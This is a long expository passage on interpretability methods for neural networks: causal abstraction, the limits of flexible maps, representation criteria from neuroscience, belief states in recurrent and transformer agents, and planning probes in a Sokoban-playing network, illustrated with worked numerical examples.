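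If the network's output matches the algorithm's after every swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, which means a simpler description that correctly predicts the effects of interventions. For the sub-grid network, the causal model has three variables, x, y and z, and three rules that give each agent's returns from two of those variables. There are about three million pairs of positions, so testing all pairs for all three neurons takes about nine million swaps.

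Real networks rarely pass every test. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops the general theory, measures partial success with interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that classify whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or leaves it open. They knew a correct algorithm because they had used it to label the data. The algorithm works out how matching parts of the two sentences relate, for example that an odd idea is an idea, and combines these relations step by step. A network based on BERT, a pretrained language model, classified 88.5 per cent of the test examples correctly. An LSTM, an older type of network, classified 46.3 per cent correctly without pretraining.

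The researchers took 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly and tried swaps on all one million ordered pairs. For each step of the algorithm, they looked for the largest group of examples in which every swap succeeded. At least one swap in the group had to change the correct answer, since otherwise a location with no effect could pass. The BERT network had a substantial group for almost every step, while the LSTM's groups were much smaller. The algorithm therefore describes part of the BERT network's behaviour, but only on those groups of examples.

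Probes trained on the same network detected the relation between the two object phrases at nearly every location tested, even after controlling for what the probes could learn by themselves. The swaps worked at only a few locations, and worked best at one in the fourth layer. Someone relying on the probes alone would have concluded that the network used this relation almost everywhere.

### Maps that make the test too easy

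If a feature is spread over several neurons, the investigator needs a map that extracts it before the swap. For example, if one neuron holds x + y and another holds x − y, the position (3, 8) gives the values 11 and −5. The investigator recovers x = 3 and y = 8, replaces the 3 with a 9, and converts the pair back into 17 and 1. The encoder produces these same values at (9, 8), so the decoder should produce the output for that position.

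This map is linear, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows curved maps of any complexity, provided they are invertible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom makes the test empty. With unrestricted maps, any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. Their proof has five assumptions:

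- The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- Every layer has activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions explain why the result holds. Since every input produces a different activation, a sufficiently complicated map can assign each activation the algorithm's intermediate values for that input. After a swap, the map can convert the new combination of values into an activation that produces the required output. The swap then succeeds because of the map, regardless of what the network computes.

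Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. In one task, language models had to name the person who receives something in a short story. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the answer is Juana. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. The researchers tested models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a flexible map, the accuracy on swaps reached 100 per cent even for models with random weights, which could not do the task.

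In a second task, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of vectors were alike, meaning that both pairs matched or both differed. With the most complex map, an untrained network exceeded 80 per cent. With linear maps, the intermediate results had seemed easy to find in the trained network's early layers and hard to find in its third. This difference disappeared with flexible maps, so the conclusion about where the network stored these results depended on the choice of map.

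Deriving the prediction from an optimal policy does not prevent this problem. The policy determines the correct outcome of each swap in advance, but the investigator trains the map to produce those outcomes.

Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it works on new inputs. When they tested the language models on names that had not appeared in training, the flexible maps failed, although they had done well on new sentences with familiar names. This suggests that ordinary test data are not enough, and that a map should also be tested on values absent from its training data.

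The investigator can also restrict the map to a linear one, which Sutter and colleagues advise when there is reason to think the network stores the features linearly. In the largest language model they tested, the success of linear maps rose roughly as the model's own ability did, while a complex map succeeded throughout training. This makes linear maps look more informative, but the researchers say they cannot justify that intuition formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even a linear map may have learned some of the task.

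The strictest choice is to swap single neurons without a map. The check in the sub-grid world does this, so the objection matters little there. There are only 336 ways to assign three coordinates to eight neurons, and the filter readings narrow these to six. Nothing in the test can learn the task instead of the network. The objection matters much more for codes spread over many neurons.

For those codes, the investigator should also fit the same type of map to an untrained network, the baseline already recommended for scores.

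Even a strict test leaves some questions about the algorithm unanswered. Decoder 1 might calculate the distance to the goal and then the return, or it might store something closer to a table with one entry for each pair of coordinates. Both versions give the same answer after every swap in the latent layer. The optimal policy determines the correct answer but not how the decoder computes it. Telling the two versions apart would require interventions inside the decoder.

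### What it takes to call a response a representation

Neuroscientists have a similar problem with brain activity, and they cannot read every connection or control every input. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, sort the evidence they use into four kinds. Let s be the feature of interest, n the other features and r the neural response. With H for uncertainty and I for mutual information, both in bits, the first three kinds are:

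- **Sensitivity**, I(s; r) / H(s), the share of the feature's variation that the response captures.
- **Specificity**, I(s; r) / H(r), the share of the response's variation that carries information about the feature.
- **Invariance**, 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s), which is 1 if the other features explain none of the variation that remains once s is known.

The fourth is **functionality**, which means that later processing uses the information. It has no comparable formula, because use is causal and statistical dependence alone cannot establish causation. Pohl and colleagues give the example of a brain area that receives activity spilling over from a neighbouring area. Its response may carry information about both an apple's ripeness and a person's decision to eat it, without influencing the decision.

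The four criteria distinguish between neurons in the sub-grid world that would look the same under a single score. The table weights all positions equally and leaves out the filter's noise except when judging invariance, because without noise the invariance formula would give zero divided by zero for a neuron that depends only on x.

| Neuron | Sensitivity to x | Specificity to x | Invariant to y and z? | What decoder 1 can use it for |
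|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | Yes | Direction and distance |
| x, blocked by the global filter | 1 | 1 | Yes | Nothing |
| Only whether x is below, at or above 6 | 0.37 | 1 | Yes | Direction |
| (x − 6)² | 0.77 | 1 | Yes | Distance |
| x + 12y | 1 | 0.5 | No | Direction and distance |

The first two rows differ only in the last column, so they can't be distinguished by analyzing the responses alone. The last column lists possible uses of the feature, and only an intervention can show that decoder 1 uses it in those ways.

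Pohl and colleagues set no minimum score for any of the four kinds of evidence, and they do not expect perfect values because brains are noisy. They consider a claim strong when several studies together provide all four. They also leave open the philosophical question of what a representation is. For the sub-grid network, a full claim that neuron 1 represents x would need sweeps or scores over the whole grid, along with swaps that affect decoders 1 and 3 as predicted but not decoder 2. The published results cover the responses on two planes and the filter readings.

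Research on place cells provides a biological counterpart to the swap. These cells, in a brain region called the hippocampus, fire when an animal is at a particular location. In one experiment that Pohl and colleagues describe, researchers stimulated cells associated with a place where the animal had previously received a reward, and the animal behaved as if it were there. This is stronger evidence than just any change in behaviour would be, because the change matched the location that the cells were thought to represent.

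A claim about what a network represents can remain in dispute even after successful interventions, as has happened with number in the parietal cortex, a region towards the back of the brain. Some neurons there respond to the number of items an animal sees. Magnetic stimulation of the region impaired people's processing of number, and drugs that switched off such neurons in monkeys stopped the animals' responses to number. But in a brain-imaging study of people, the number that produced the strongest response depended on the size of the items. Another study found that overlapping areas responded to number and to the printed size of numerals. The region may therefore represent a mixture of number and size rather than number alone.

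Switching neurons off could not settle this, because it would impair judgements of number in either case. The sub-grid network has the same ambiguity if neuron 1 stores x + y. Clamping that neuron would disrupt decoder 2, which does not need x, as well as decoder 1, so the disruption to decoder 1 would not confirm that the network uses x.

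## Features spread over several neurons

Sometimes no latent neuron matches any feature on the investigator's list, even though the layer as a whole contains all of them. Each neuron holds a mixture of features, so comparing neurons with features one at a time makes it look as if the network failed to learn them. This happened in two of the physics experiments behind the method.

### Two qubits and two planets

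In the two-qubit experiment by Poulsen Nautrup et al., the three neurons for each qubit stored combinations of its Bloch components. These are the x, y and z coordinates of the point that represents the qubit's state in a ball of radius 1.

The formula for a measurement explains the mixing. Each measurement on one qubit has a direction n, and the probability of the first of its two outcomes is

p = ½(1 + n·r) = ½(1 + n₁x + n₂y + n₃z).

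Rotating r and n together leaves this sum unchanged. The encoder can therefore store coordinates along any three perpendicular axes, as long as the decoder uses the same axes for the measurement. The training data did not favour the standard axes either, because the encoder received the outcome probabilities of 75 randomly chosen measurements, and each question to a decoder was another list of 75 probabilities.

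The division between the two qubits does follow from the tasks. A suitable hypothesis is that three neurons, as a group, represent the three components of one qubit and stay constant when only the other qubit changes. The other nine of the 15 neurons in use should describe the correlations between the qubits. The published plots show only the six single-qubit neurons, so the evidence for the role of the other nine is their number and that only the third decoder used them.

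Iten and colleagues found a similar mixture when they gave SciNet the angles of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and trained it to predict the same two angles for each of the following weeks. In the simulation, Earth and Mars moved around the Sun on circular orbits at constant speed. SciNet had two latent neurons and could only add a constant to each from one week to the next. Mars's angle as seen from Earth does not fit this rule, because Mars sometimes appears to move backwards in the sky. The planets' angles as seen from the Sun, called heliocentric angles, do fit it, since they grow by about 6.9° a week for Earth and 3.7° for Mars.

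SciNet's typical error was below 0.4 per cent of a full circle, and its neurons stored linear combinations of the two heliocentric angles. The weekly rule cannot single out the individual angles, because any weighted sum of them also grows at a constant rate. Their plain sum, for example, grows by 10.6° a week. In a summary box, Iten and colleagues describe the neurons as storing the angles themselves, but their main text and plots show only that the neurons store linear combinations.

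The rule would even have allowed some nonlinear codes. If the angles φ₁ and φ₂ grow by ω₁ and ω₂ each week, the quantity ω₂φ₁ − ω₁φ₂ never changes. A neuron could encode one of the angles plus any function of this quantity, and its value would still grow by a constant each week. So the rule alone did not guarantee the linear mixture that the experiment found.

An angle may also need two neurons because it wraps around. The angles 359° and 1° are neighbours, but a neuron that stores the angle as a number gives them values at opposite ends of its range. Storing the cosine and sine in two neurons avoids this jump. Iten and colleagues saw a trace of this problem in an earlier qubit experiment, where a third latent neuron reduced the prediction error slightly further even though two numbers are enough to describe the states they used. An investigator who expects an angle should therefore list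 its cosine and sine as features, because no linear map recovers the angle from them.

### Comparing groups of neurons

Suppose two neurons in the sub-grid world hold rotated coordinates:

u = 0.8x + 0.6y and v = −0.6x + 0.8y.

Over the full grid, u has an R² of 0.64 with x and 0.36 with y, and v has the reverse. Each neuron looks like a poor copy of both features. At (3, 8), the neurons have the values 7.2 and 4.6. A linear map turns these back into the coordinates:

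x = 0.8u − 0.6v = 5.76 − 2.76 = 3

y = 0.6u + 0.8v = 4.32 + 3.68 = 8

The weighted sums of u and v form the same set as the weighted sums of x and y. Such a set is a subspace, and two regressions can test whether the neurons and the features span the same one.

1. Record every neuron and every expected feature at many positions.
2. Fit each feature as a weighted sum of all the neurons plus a constant. A low R² in this forward regression means that the neurons lack part of the feature, or hold it in a curved form.
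3. Fit each neuron as a weighted sum of all the features plus a constant. A low R² in this reverse regression means that the neurons hold something else as well.
4. Calculate both values of R² on positions that the fits did not use.

The table below shows how the results distinguish several codes when the expected features are x and y. The two regression columns give averages over the features and over the neurons.

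| Neurons | Best single neuron for x | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| u, v | 0.64 | 1 | 1 |
| u, v, z | 0.64 | 1 | 0.67 |
| u, u again | 0.64 | 0.50 | 1 |

Testing on new positions in step 4 matters more here than for single neurons, because a regression on many neurons can reach a high R² by chance. With m neurons of noise and n positions, the average R² on the fitted positions is m/(n − 1). For 64 neurons, that is 0.45 on one plane of 144 positions and 0.04 on the full grid.

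The investigator also has to decide which transformations count as a match. The choice should depend on what the tasks leave open.

| Transformation | Example | Where it is appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering and rescaling | x and y become −2y and x | Different decoders need different features, as in the sub-grid world |
| Rotation within a group | x and y become u and v | A decoder always uses the features together, as with one qubit |
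| Any invertible linear map | x and y become x and x + y | The training rule permits all weighted sums, as in the solar system |
| Any invertible curved map | x and y become x³ and y + x² | The only question is whether the information is present |

The filters' noise narrows the choice of mixtures for the qubits. Suppose x and y vary independently and equally, and each neuron has noise variance σ². If the neurons store rotated coordinates, each recovered feature also has noise variance σ². If they instead store x and (x + y)/√2, the decoder must recover y by multiplying the second value by √2 and subtracting the first, which gives a noise variance of 2σ² + σ² = 3σ². Training with noise therefore favours perpendicular mixtures. An investigator can test this by checking whether the fitted weights form a rotation.

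### Beliefs as the expected representation

The agents in the sub-grid world can choose a good move from their current position alone. In many other tasks, an agent cannot observe everything that matters, so it has to combine its observations over time. It then needs a belief state, the probability distribution over the hidden states given everything observed so far. Once an agent has the correct belief state, knowing more about its history cannot improve its decisions.

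The belief b changes with every action a and every new observation o′. For each possible new state s′,

b′(s′) = O(o′|s′) · Σₛ T(s′|s, a) b(s) / P(o′).

T is the probability of moving from s to s′, O is the probability of the observation in the new state, and P(o′) is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

For example, suppose a treasure lies behind the left or the right door. Before each signal, the treasure switches doors with probability 0.1. The signal then names the correct door with probability 0.8, and the agent guesses a door. At the start, both doors are equally likely. After one "left" signal, the belief in the left door is 0.8. A second "left" signal changes it as follows:

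1. The treasure may have moved, so the probability of the left door before the new signal is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.
2. A "left" signal has probability 0.8 if the treasure is on the left and 0.2 if it is on the right. Multiplying gives 0.8 × 0.74 = 0.592 for left and 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.052 for right.
3. The two products add up to 0.644, so the new belief in the left door is 0.592 / 0.644 = 0.92.

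| "Left" signals so far | Belief in the left door | Best guess now | Best guess if the next signal is "right" | Chance that the next signal is "left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | Left | Right (belief 0.42) | 64% |
| 2 | 0.92 | Left | Left (belief 0.56) | 70% |
| 3 | 0.95 | Left | Left (belief 0.61) | 72% |

An optimal agent must distinguish one "left" signal from two because its next guess may differ, even though both call for the same guess now. It has much less reason to distinguish two from three, because any run of "right" signals that follows leads to the same guesses in both cases. An agent that also had to predict the next signal would need to distinguish all three.

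The formula determines the belief, but a network can store that belief in different forms. It might store the log-odds log(b/(1 − b)), which turn the beliefs 0.80, 0.92 and 0.95 into 1.4, 2.4 and 3.0. These values hold the same information, but a linear regression on them would not recover the probabilities exactly. With more than two hidden states, the belief consists of several numbers, and a network could mix them across its neurons, as it could with the components of a qubit.

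### Trained agents and Bayes-optimal agents

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compares recurrent networks with agents that update their beliefs exactly. A recurrent network has a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates after each input. The researchers meta-trained the networks, giving them a new task from the same family in every episode, so the networks learned to adapt within the episode.

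The experiments covered 14 task families with known optimal solutions. Ten required predicting, for example, the next flip of a coin with an unknown bias. The other four were bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown payoffs. Each training episode lasted 20 steps.

If every bias of the coin is equally likely beforehand, the optimal agent needs to remember only α (the number of heads plus one) and β (the number of tails plus one). It predicts heads with probability α/(α + β). Heads–tails–heads and tails–heads–heads both give α = 3 and β = 2, so the prediction after either is 3/5. Across the 14 families, the optimal agents kept between two and four numbers. The networks' hidden states had 64 numbers for the prediction tasks and 512 for the bandit tasks.

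The comparison covered behaviour and internal states. For predictions, Mikulik and colleagues measured how far the two probability distributions differed. For the bandits they compared rewards, since several policies can be optimal. To compare the states, they gave both agents the same inputs and took these steps:

1. Reduce the network's state to as many principal components (the directions of greatest variation) as the optimal agent has numbers. After training, these components accounted for 88 to 97 per cent of the variance.
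2. Train a small neural network to map one agent's states to the other's, using 500 episodes.
3. On 500 new episodes, measure the error of the mapped states.
4. Let the second agent continue from the mapped state, and compare its output with the first agent's.

The trained networks behaved almost indistinguishably from the optimal agents. Mapping the networks' states to the optimal states also worked well, with small differences in both states and outputs. Mapping in the opposite direction sometimes produced noticeably different outputs. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks store more than they need, such as the order of the coin flips. One optimal state then corresponds to several network states, and the optimal state alone doesn't determine which is right. The method may also contribute to the mismatch, because when the researchers inserted an optimal state into a network, they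 set all the remaining principal components to their averages, which may have produced states that the network never reaches by itself.

Untrained networks also had low state errors, especially in the bandit tasks. A large random recurrent network tends to give every history a different state, and a flexible map can then extract the counts from those states. A low state error alone is therefore weak evidence that training produced a belief. Comparing outputs is a stricter test, because the mapped state must also lead to the right prediction or action. Mikulik and colleagues therefore call two agents structurally equivalent only if both the state and output differences are small.

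### Information about beliefs in recurrent networks

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, measured the mutual information between hidden states and beliefs, so they didn't have to choose a map between the two. They trained five types of recurrent network to estimate the optimal value of every action, known as the Q-function. A separate network estimated a lower bound on the mutual information at intervals during training. They averaged each result over four training runs.

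One environment is a T-shaped maze. The agent learns at the start whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end of a corridor, and must remember this until it reaches the crossroads. In another environment, the agent walks on a mountain and observes only a noisy measurement of its altitude. A harder version also hides the direction the agent faces. The following table shows how closely the information about the belief tracked the agents' returns.

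| Environment | Linear correlation | Rank correlation | Least information among the best policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-maze, length 50 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 5 bits |
| T-maze, length 100 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 5 bits |
| T-maze, length 50, with random moves | 0.55 | 0.64 | 4.5 bits |
| Mountain | 0.59 | 0.30 | – |
| Mountain, unknown direction | 0.60 | 0.62 | – |

The maze of length 50 has 102 non-terminal states, so a belief there can carry at most log₂ 102 = 6.67 bits. The best networks reached about 6.5. The policy requires far less, because an agent that can recognise the crossroads needs to remember only one bit, which way to turn. Estimating the Q-function requires more, because with a discount factor of 0.98, a treasure worth 4 is worth only about 1.5 when it is 50 steps away, so the network must keep track of its position in the corridor. The minimum of 5 bits applies to networks trained in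 this way, and other agents might solve the maze with less.

The correlations could partly reflect better exploration, because Lambrechts and colleagues collected the histories with the policy that the network had at the time. A poor policy that stays near the start visits few states, so the beliefs vary little and the hidden states can carry little information about them. The researchers therefore repeated the measurement with other policies, including a completely random one that stayed the same throughout training. The information was lower when the actions were more random, but it still increased, so better exploration is not the whole explanation.

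They also added hidden variables that drifted randomly and had no effect on the reward. During training, the networks' information about these variables fell while their information about the relevant ones rose. This matches the prediction from the optimal policy, much like the absence of z in the first sub-grid decoder. But with four such variables in the T-maze, the hidden state still carried more bits about them than about the relevant state, because the irrelevant variables have much more entropy. A hypothesis about what information should be absent may therefore have to predict that the information declines, rather than that it falls to zero.

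As with the scrambled code for x, mutual information does not show how the belief is arranged.

### The geometry of beliefs in a transformer

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) tests the arrangement itself. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models, and the residual stream is the list of activations that each layer reads and adds to. The experiment used a transformer trained to predict the next symbol in sequences from Mess3, an artificial process with three hidden states.

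The three probabilities in a belief about Mess3 add up to 1, so each belief is a point in a triangle. Every new symbol moves the point by a fixed rule. Applying a few such rules repeatedly in different orders produces a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller versions of itself. The researchers could calculate this pattern from the process without looking at the transformer.

Researchers recorded the residual stream at every position in the input sequences and looked for a linear map from the activations to the beliefs. The map produced a two-dimensional pattern that closely resembled the predicted fractal. Closer matches were associated with lower prediction error.

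This is the forward regression described above, with beliefs as the features. Restricting the map to be linear makes the result much stronger than a match through a flexible map. A linear map can rotate, stretch and flatten the activations but cannot bend them, so the fine detail of the fractal must already have been in the activations. The result also goes beyond what the theory requires, since log-odds would have worked equally well for prediction. The fit alone does not show which of these directions the transformer uses, which would take an intervention.

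### Optimal behaviour without a compact belief

Kuo (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, reports that meta-trained reinforcement learning agents often fail to learn the compact belief state even though their policies are close to Bayes-optimal. Kuo added modules that learn to predict the agent's future observations, and compared agents with and without these modules by mapping states between each agent and the optimal solution, as Mikulik and colleagues had done.

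The agents with predictive modules came closer to the optimal beliefs across a wide range of tasks, including those where both kinds of agent had optimal policies. In difficult tasks that required an agent to seek information, only the agents with these modules learned both the optimal policy and the optimal representation. Their better representations also helped them generalise.

The treasure example suggests why prediction helps. Two and three "left" signals call for the same guesses in most situations that can follow, so training on rewards does little to make an agent separate them. The chance of another "left" signal is 70 per cent after two and 72 per cent after three, so training a network to predict signals favours separating them at least slightly. Training only on rewards also does not require a network to merge two histories with the same belief, such as heads–tails–heads and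 tails–heads–heads, because the network can act perfectly while keeping them apart.

Kuo's result is compatible with the good matches that Mikulik and colleagues found, because their networks also seemed to store more than the minimum. A network can store the information needed for the belief in a form that is far from compact. An investigator who expects exactly the belief would then get a high forward score and a low reverse score.

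Another approach is to store the belief in a dedicated part of the network. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) proposes a recurrent network whose state has two parts, μ for what the agent believes and Σ for how uncertain it is. In the simplest version, the network keeps one running total of its inputs and another of some function of those inputs. If the function is squaring, for example, the inputs 2, 4 and 6 give totals of 12 and 56. The mean is 12/3 = 4, and the variance is 56/3 − 4² ≈ 2.7.

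With this design, an investigator knows where to look, but the labels are not evidence of what training puts there. The recurrence alone does not force μ to equal the mean of the correct belief, so the investigator still has to compute that belief and compare it with both parts.

### Codes that keep changing after behaviour settles

A network's representation can also change while its behaviour stays almost the same. Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning*, trained agents to find an invisible goal in a simulated maze. The long route was always open, but a pink wall blocked the shortcut in all but a fraction p of the episodes. The researchers trained separate agents with values of p from 0.1 to 0.8. At 36 points during training, they froze a copy of each agent, tested it in the same 100 episodes, and recorded the 64 neurons of its recurrent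 layer.

Many single neurons responded to the agent's location. Liu and Borisyuk measured how consistent each neuron's activity was across neighbouring places. This consistency improved quickly, then levelled off at about the time the agents had mastered the long route. The agents' use of the shortcut kept improving long afterwards.

To examine the layer as a whole, the researchers took moments before the agent reached the final corridor and sorted them into two sets by the route it went on to take. Many of the positions in the two sets were similar. The researchers then paired the activity patterns of one set with those of the other so that the total distance between pairs was as small as possible. The separation score was the average distance between paired patterns, divided by the largest distance between any two patterns.

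The score rose throughout training. The agents trained with p = 0.8 reached about 90 per cent shortcut use after roughly two million steps and improved little after that, but their score kept rising. The spatial consistency of single neurons had levelled off early, so measuring it would not have revealed this later change.

A change in behaviour could produce such a rise without any change in the code. As an agent learns, it takes the long route mostly when the pink wall is there, so the two sets contain increasingly different views. Liu and Borisyuk therefore repeated the analysis using only episodes with the shortcut open. They also took one agent that had used the shortcut about 60 per cent of the time and replayed its actions through all the networks. The separation still grew in both tests, but the differences between agents trained with different values of p shrank or disappeared, so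 behaviour accounted for part of the original effect.

The replay shows that the networks became better at separating the two routes. Liu and Borisyuk interpret this separation as information about the agent's intended route, but the replay does not show that it was a plan or that it guided the agents' choices. Another agent had chosen the actions in the replay, so the network was responding to a route it had not planned. Agents on different routes also tend to face different ways and have different recent views, which a recurrent layer can remember. Liu and Borisyuk suggest disabling selected neurons as a future test.

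Lambrechts and colleagues similarly found that, in the T-maze, the hidden states kept gaining information about the relevant variables and losing information about the irrelevant ones after the policy had become optimal. In both studies the network also had to estimate returns, and these estimates might still have been improving after the choice of actions had settled. Liu and Borisyuk leave the cause open and propose examining the gradients that continue to change the network.

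These results limit what an investigator can infer from optimal behaviour. If two histories call for clearly different actions, now or later, an agent that acts optimally must distinguish them. The investigator cannot tell from its behaviour which other histories it distinguishes, how it arranges the information, or whether that arrangement has stopped changing. A comparison made when the return first levels off may therefore give a different result from one made later. An investigator can check whether it does by saving the network at several points after the return levels off and running the same regressions on the same inputs for each saved copy.

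## Systems whose solution or features are unknown

In the sub-grid world, an investigator can work out the optimal policy on paper, name the features it depends on, and run the encoder on every position. Most systems lack at least one of these advantages. Nobody knows the optimal policy for chess, although anyone can list the pieces and their squares. A computer can find the shortest solution to a small puzzle, but we may still not know which features of the puzzle matter. A version of the sub-grid world with twenty coordinates would still have a simple solution and known features, but it would have too many positions to run the encoder on all of them.

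Poulsen Nautrup et al. describe the representations in their examples as "small and simple enough to be interpretable by hand" and say that more complex problems may need additional methods. They also do not expect their method to scale to general quantum states. Describing an arbitrary state of n qubits takes 4ⁿ − 1 numbers, which is 15 for two qubits and 1,048,575 for ten.

### Too many states to list

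Three coordinates with 12 values each give 1,728 states, while twenty give 12²⁰, or about 3.8 × 10²¹. Running the encoder on every state of the larger system at a million states per second would take about 120 million years.

Sweeping two features at a time takes far fewer states. Twenty features form 190 pairs with 144 combinations each, so the sweeps take 27,360 states in total, or 23,211 without the overlaps. But they miss interactions among three or more features, such as the product of three coordinates in the earlier neuron. Sweeping every group of three takes about two million states and still misses interactions among four.

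Random sampling works better for the ratio η², which measures how much of a neuron's variance comes from one feature. To estimate it for x, the investigator takes three steps:

1. Draw a random state and record the neuron.
2. Keep x, draw new values for the other nineteen features, and record the neuron again.
3. Repeat this for many pairs of states, and calculate the correlation between the first and second recordings.

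The correlation estimates η² because the two states in each pair share only x, so any systematic agreement between the recordings must come from x. With 10,000 pairs, the typical error is roughly 0.01 or less, whether the environment has three features or twenty. The first recordings can be reused for every feature, so testing all twenty takes 210,000 encoder runs.

Sampling can still miss rare cases. If a neuron responds only when four features take particular values, it responds in one state out of 20,736. A sample of 10,000 states has only a 38 per cent chance of including such a state. An investigator can construct one, but only after suspecting that the combination matters.

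Larger networks also produce more accidental matches. The published sub-grid network has eight latent neurons and three features, so there are 24 pairings to check. A network with 19,200 activations, like one of the puzzle-playing networks below, has 384,000 pairings with twenty features. If one pairing in a thousand scored well by chance, the investigator would find about 384 meaningless matches.

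### An exact solver in place of an argument

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player moves around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. No known formula gives the best move, but individual levels are small enough to solve by computer. A level with four boxes in an 8 × 8 area has at most about 38 million arrangements of the boxes and the player.

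*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found optimal solutions with A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of the positions it has reached and always extends the one with the smallest total of steps taken and estimated steps remaining. The estimate was the sum of each box's distance to its nearest target, counted along rows and columns. It is never too high, because each push moves one box by one square. When the smallest total on the list belongs to a finished position, no shorter solution can exist.

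Solving one level took between a few seconds and 15 minutes on a single processor. The 1,000 levels of the standard test set would therefore take at most about ten days, and the 900,000 training levels up to 26 years.

Without running the solver, an investigator can use the estimate to put an upper bound on how far an agent is from the optimum. If the four boxes are 3, 4, 2 and 5 squares from their nearest targets, every solution takes at least 14 steps, so an agent that solves the level in 20 steps wastes at most six.

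However, the shortest solution is not always optimal for the agent. Taufeeque and colleagues' agents received a reward of 1 for each box they put on a target and 10 for finishing, and lost 0.1 per step, with a discount factor of 0.97. Suppose one solution takes 30 steps and places the boxes at steps 27, 28, 29 and 30. Another takes 31 steps and places them at steps 5, 10, 15 and 31. The return is about 3.9 for the shorter solution and 4.7 for the longer one, which places three of its boxes much earlier. An investigator who used the shortest path as the reference would count the better policy as a mistake. The solver should therefore maximise the same return as the agent.

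An exact solver also leaves the features unknown. In the sub-grid world, the formula for the distance to the goal showed which coordinates the first agent needed. A solver returns a list of moves without such a formula. The investigator can still group positions that have the same best moves, but a group may contain millions of positions with no obvious shared description. Chess endgame tables likewise give the correct result for every position with only a few pieces, but without a description of what the winning positions share.

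### Plans as expected features

The rules of a game can suggest features even when its best moves are unknown. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, reasoned that what happens on a square in Sokoban depends only on the neighbouring squares. They therefore expected a network that plans to store its plan square by square. For each square, they proposed two features:

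- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, if it ever does;
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, if it ever does.

Each feature has five possible values: the four directions and "never". The researchers took the correct values from the agent's later moves, so they did not need an optimal policy.

They tested a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network whose hidden state has the same grid layout as the puzzle. It updates its three layers three times before each move. It was given no model of the game and was not trained to plan. For each square, a linear probe received the 32 activations of one layer at that square and predicted one of the two features. The probes did far better than similar probes that received the puzzle itself. Adding the activations of the eight surrounding squares barely helped, so the network seems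 to store each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

A match of this kind shows that the activations contain information about the agent's future moves, but not that those moves are good. An agent that reliably pushed every box into a corner could pass the same test. To check whether the moves are good, an investigator could read the plan from the network, carry it out in the puzzle, and compare its length and return with those of the best solution, which a solver could find.

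Bush and colleagues also changed the stored plans and report that this steered the agent. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, they made these interventions on 200 levels designed by hand. Taufeeque and colleagues worked with a DRC of their own and intervened on difficult standard levels, with about 24,000 measurements. They made the smallest change to the activations that raised a probe's output to a chosen level α. If h is the list of activations and p the probe's weights, the changed activations are

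h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / |p|².

For example, with h = (−1, 2), p = (3, 4) and α = 30, the output h·p is 5 and |p|² is 25. The formula adds (3, 4) to the activations and gives h′ = (2, 6), whose output is 6 + 24 = 30.

The table below shows how well each probe predicted its feature and how often an intervention changed the agent's action as intended. F1 is a score out of 100 that falls when a probe makes false predictions or misses true ones. Because the network seemed to resist pushes that would obviously trap a box, the researchers also reported a best case, where an intervention succeeds if any of the three alternative directions works. The last column gives the chance that at least one of three independent attempts would succeed if each had the average success rate.

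| What the probe predicts | F1 | Success rate, average (%) | Success rate, best case (%) | Three independent attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 | 87.0 |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 | 19.8 |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 | 15.6 |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 | 13.2 |

The agent's direction was fairly easy to read from the network, but changing it rarely had the intended effect. The direction of box pushes is therefore a much better candidate for a feature the network uses. The best-case figures are close to what three attempts would produce anyway, so they are weak evidence that trapped boxes explain the failures.

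### Optimal behaviour with limited computation

Taufeeque and colleagues' network sometimes moves in a cycle, returning to where it started without touching a box. Each step carries a penalty of 0.1, and no shortest solution includes such a cycle. The researchers recorded 13,702 of these cycles on levels of medium difficulty, and most began within the first five steps.

The cycles seem to give the network time to improve its plan. At the start of a cycle, the box probe had an F1 score of 51, compared with 68 at similar moments outside cycles. The score then rose faster during cycles, by 0.96 points per step instead of 0.60. When the researchers held the agent still for the first six steps of a level while the network kept computing, about three quarters of the early cycles disappeared. When they replaced individual cycles with waiting time of the same length, the agent then followed the same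 path as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of the levels.

Every cycle counts as an error under a policy derived without regard to computing time. But cycling may still be a good policy for a network that can do only a fixed amount of computation per step. A network that cycles to gain computing time may also need to store whether its plan is ready, a feature that wouldn't follow from a shortest-path argument.

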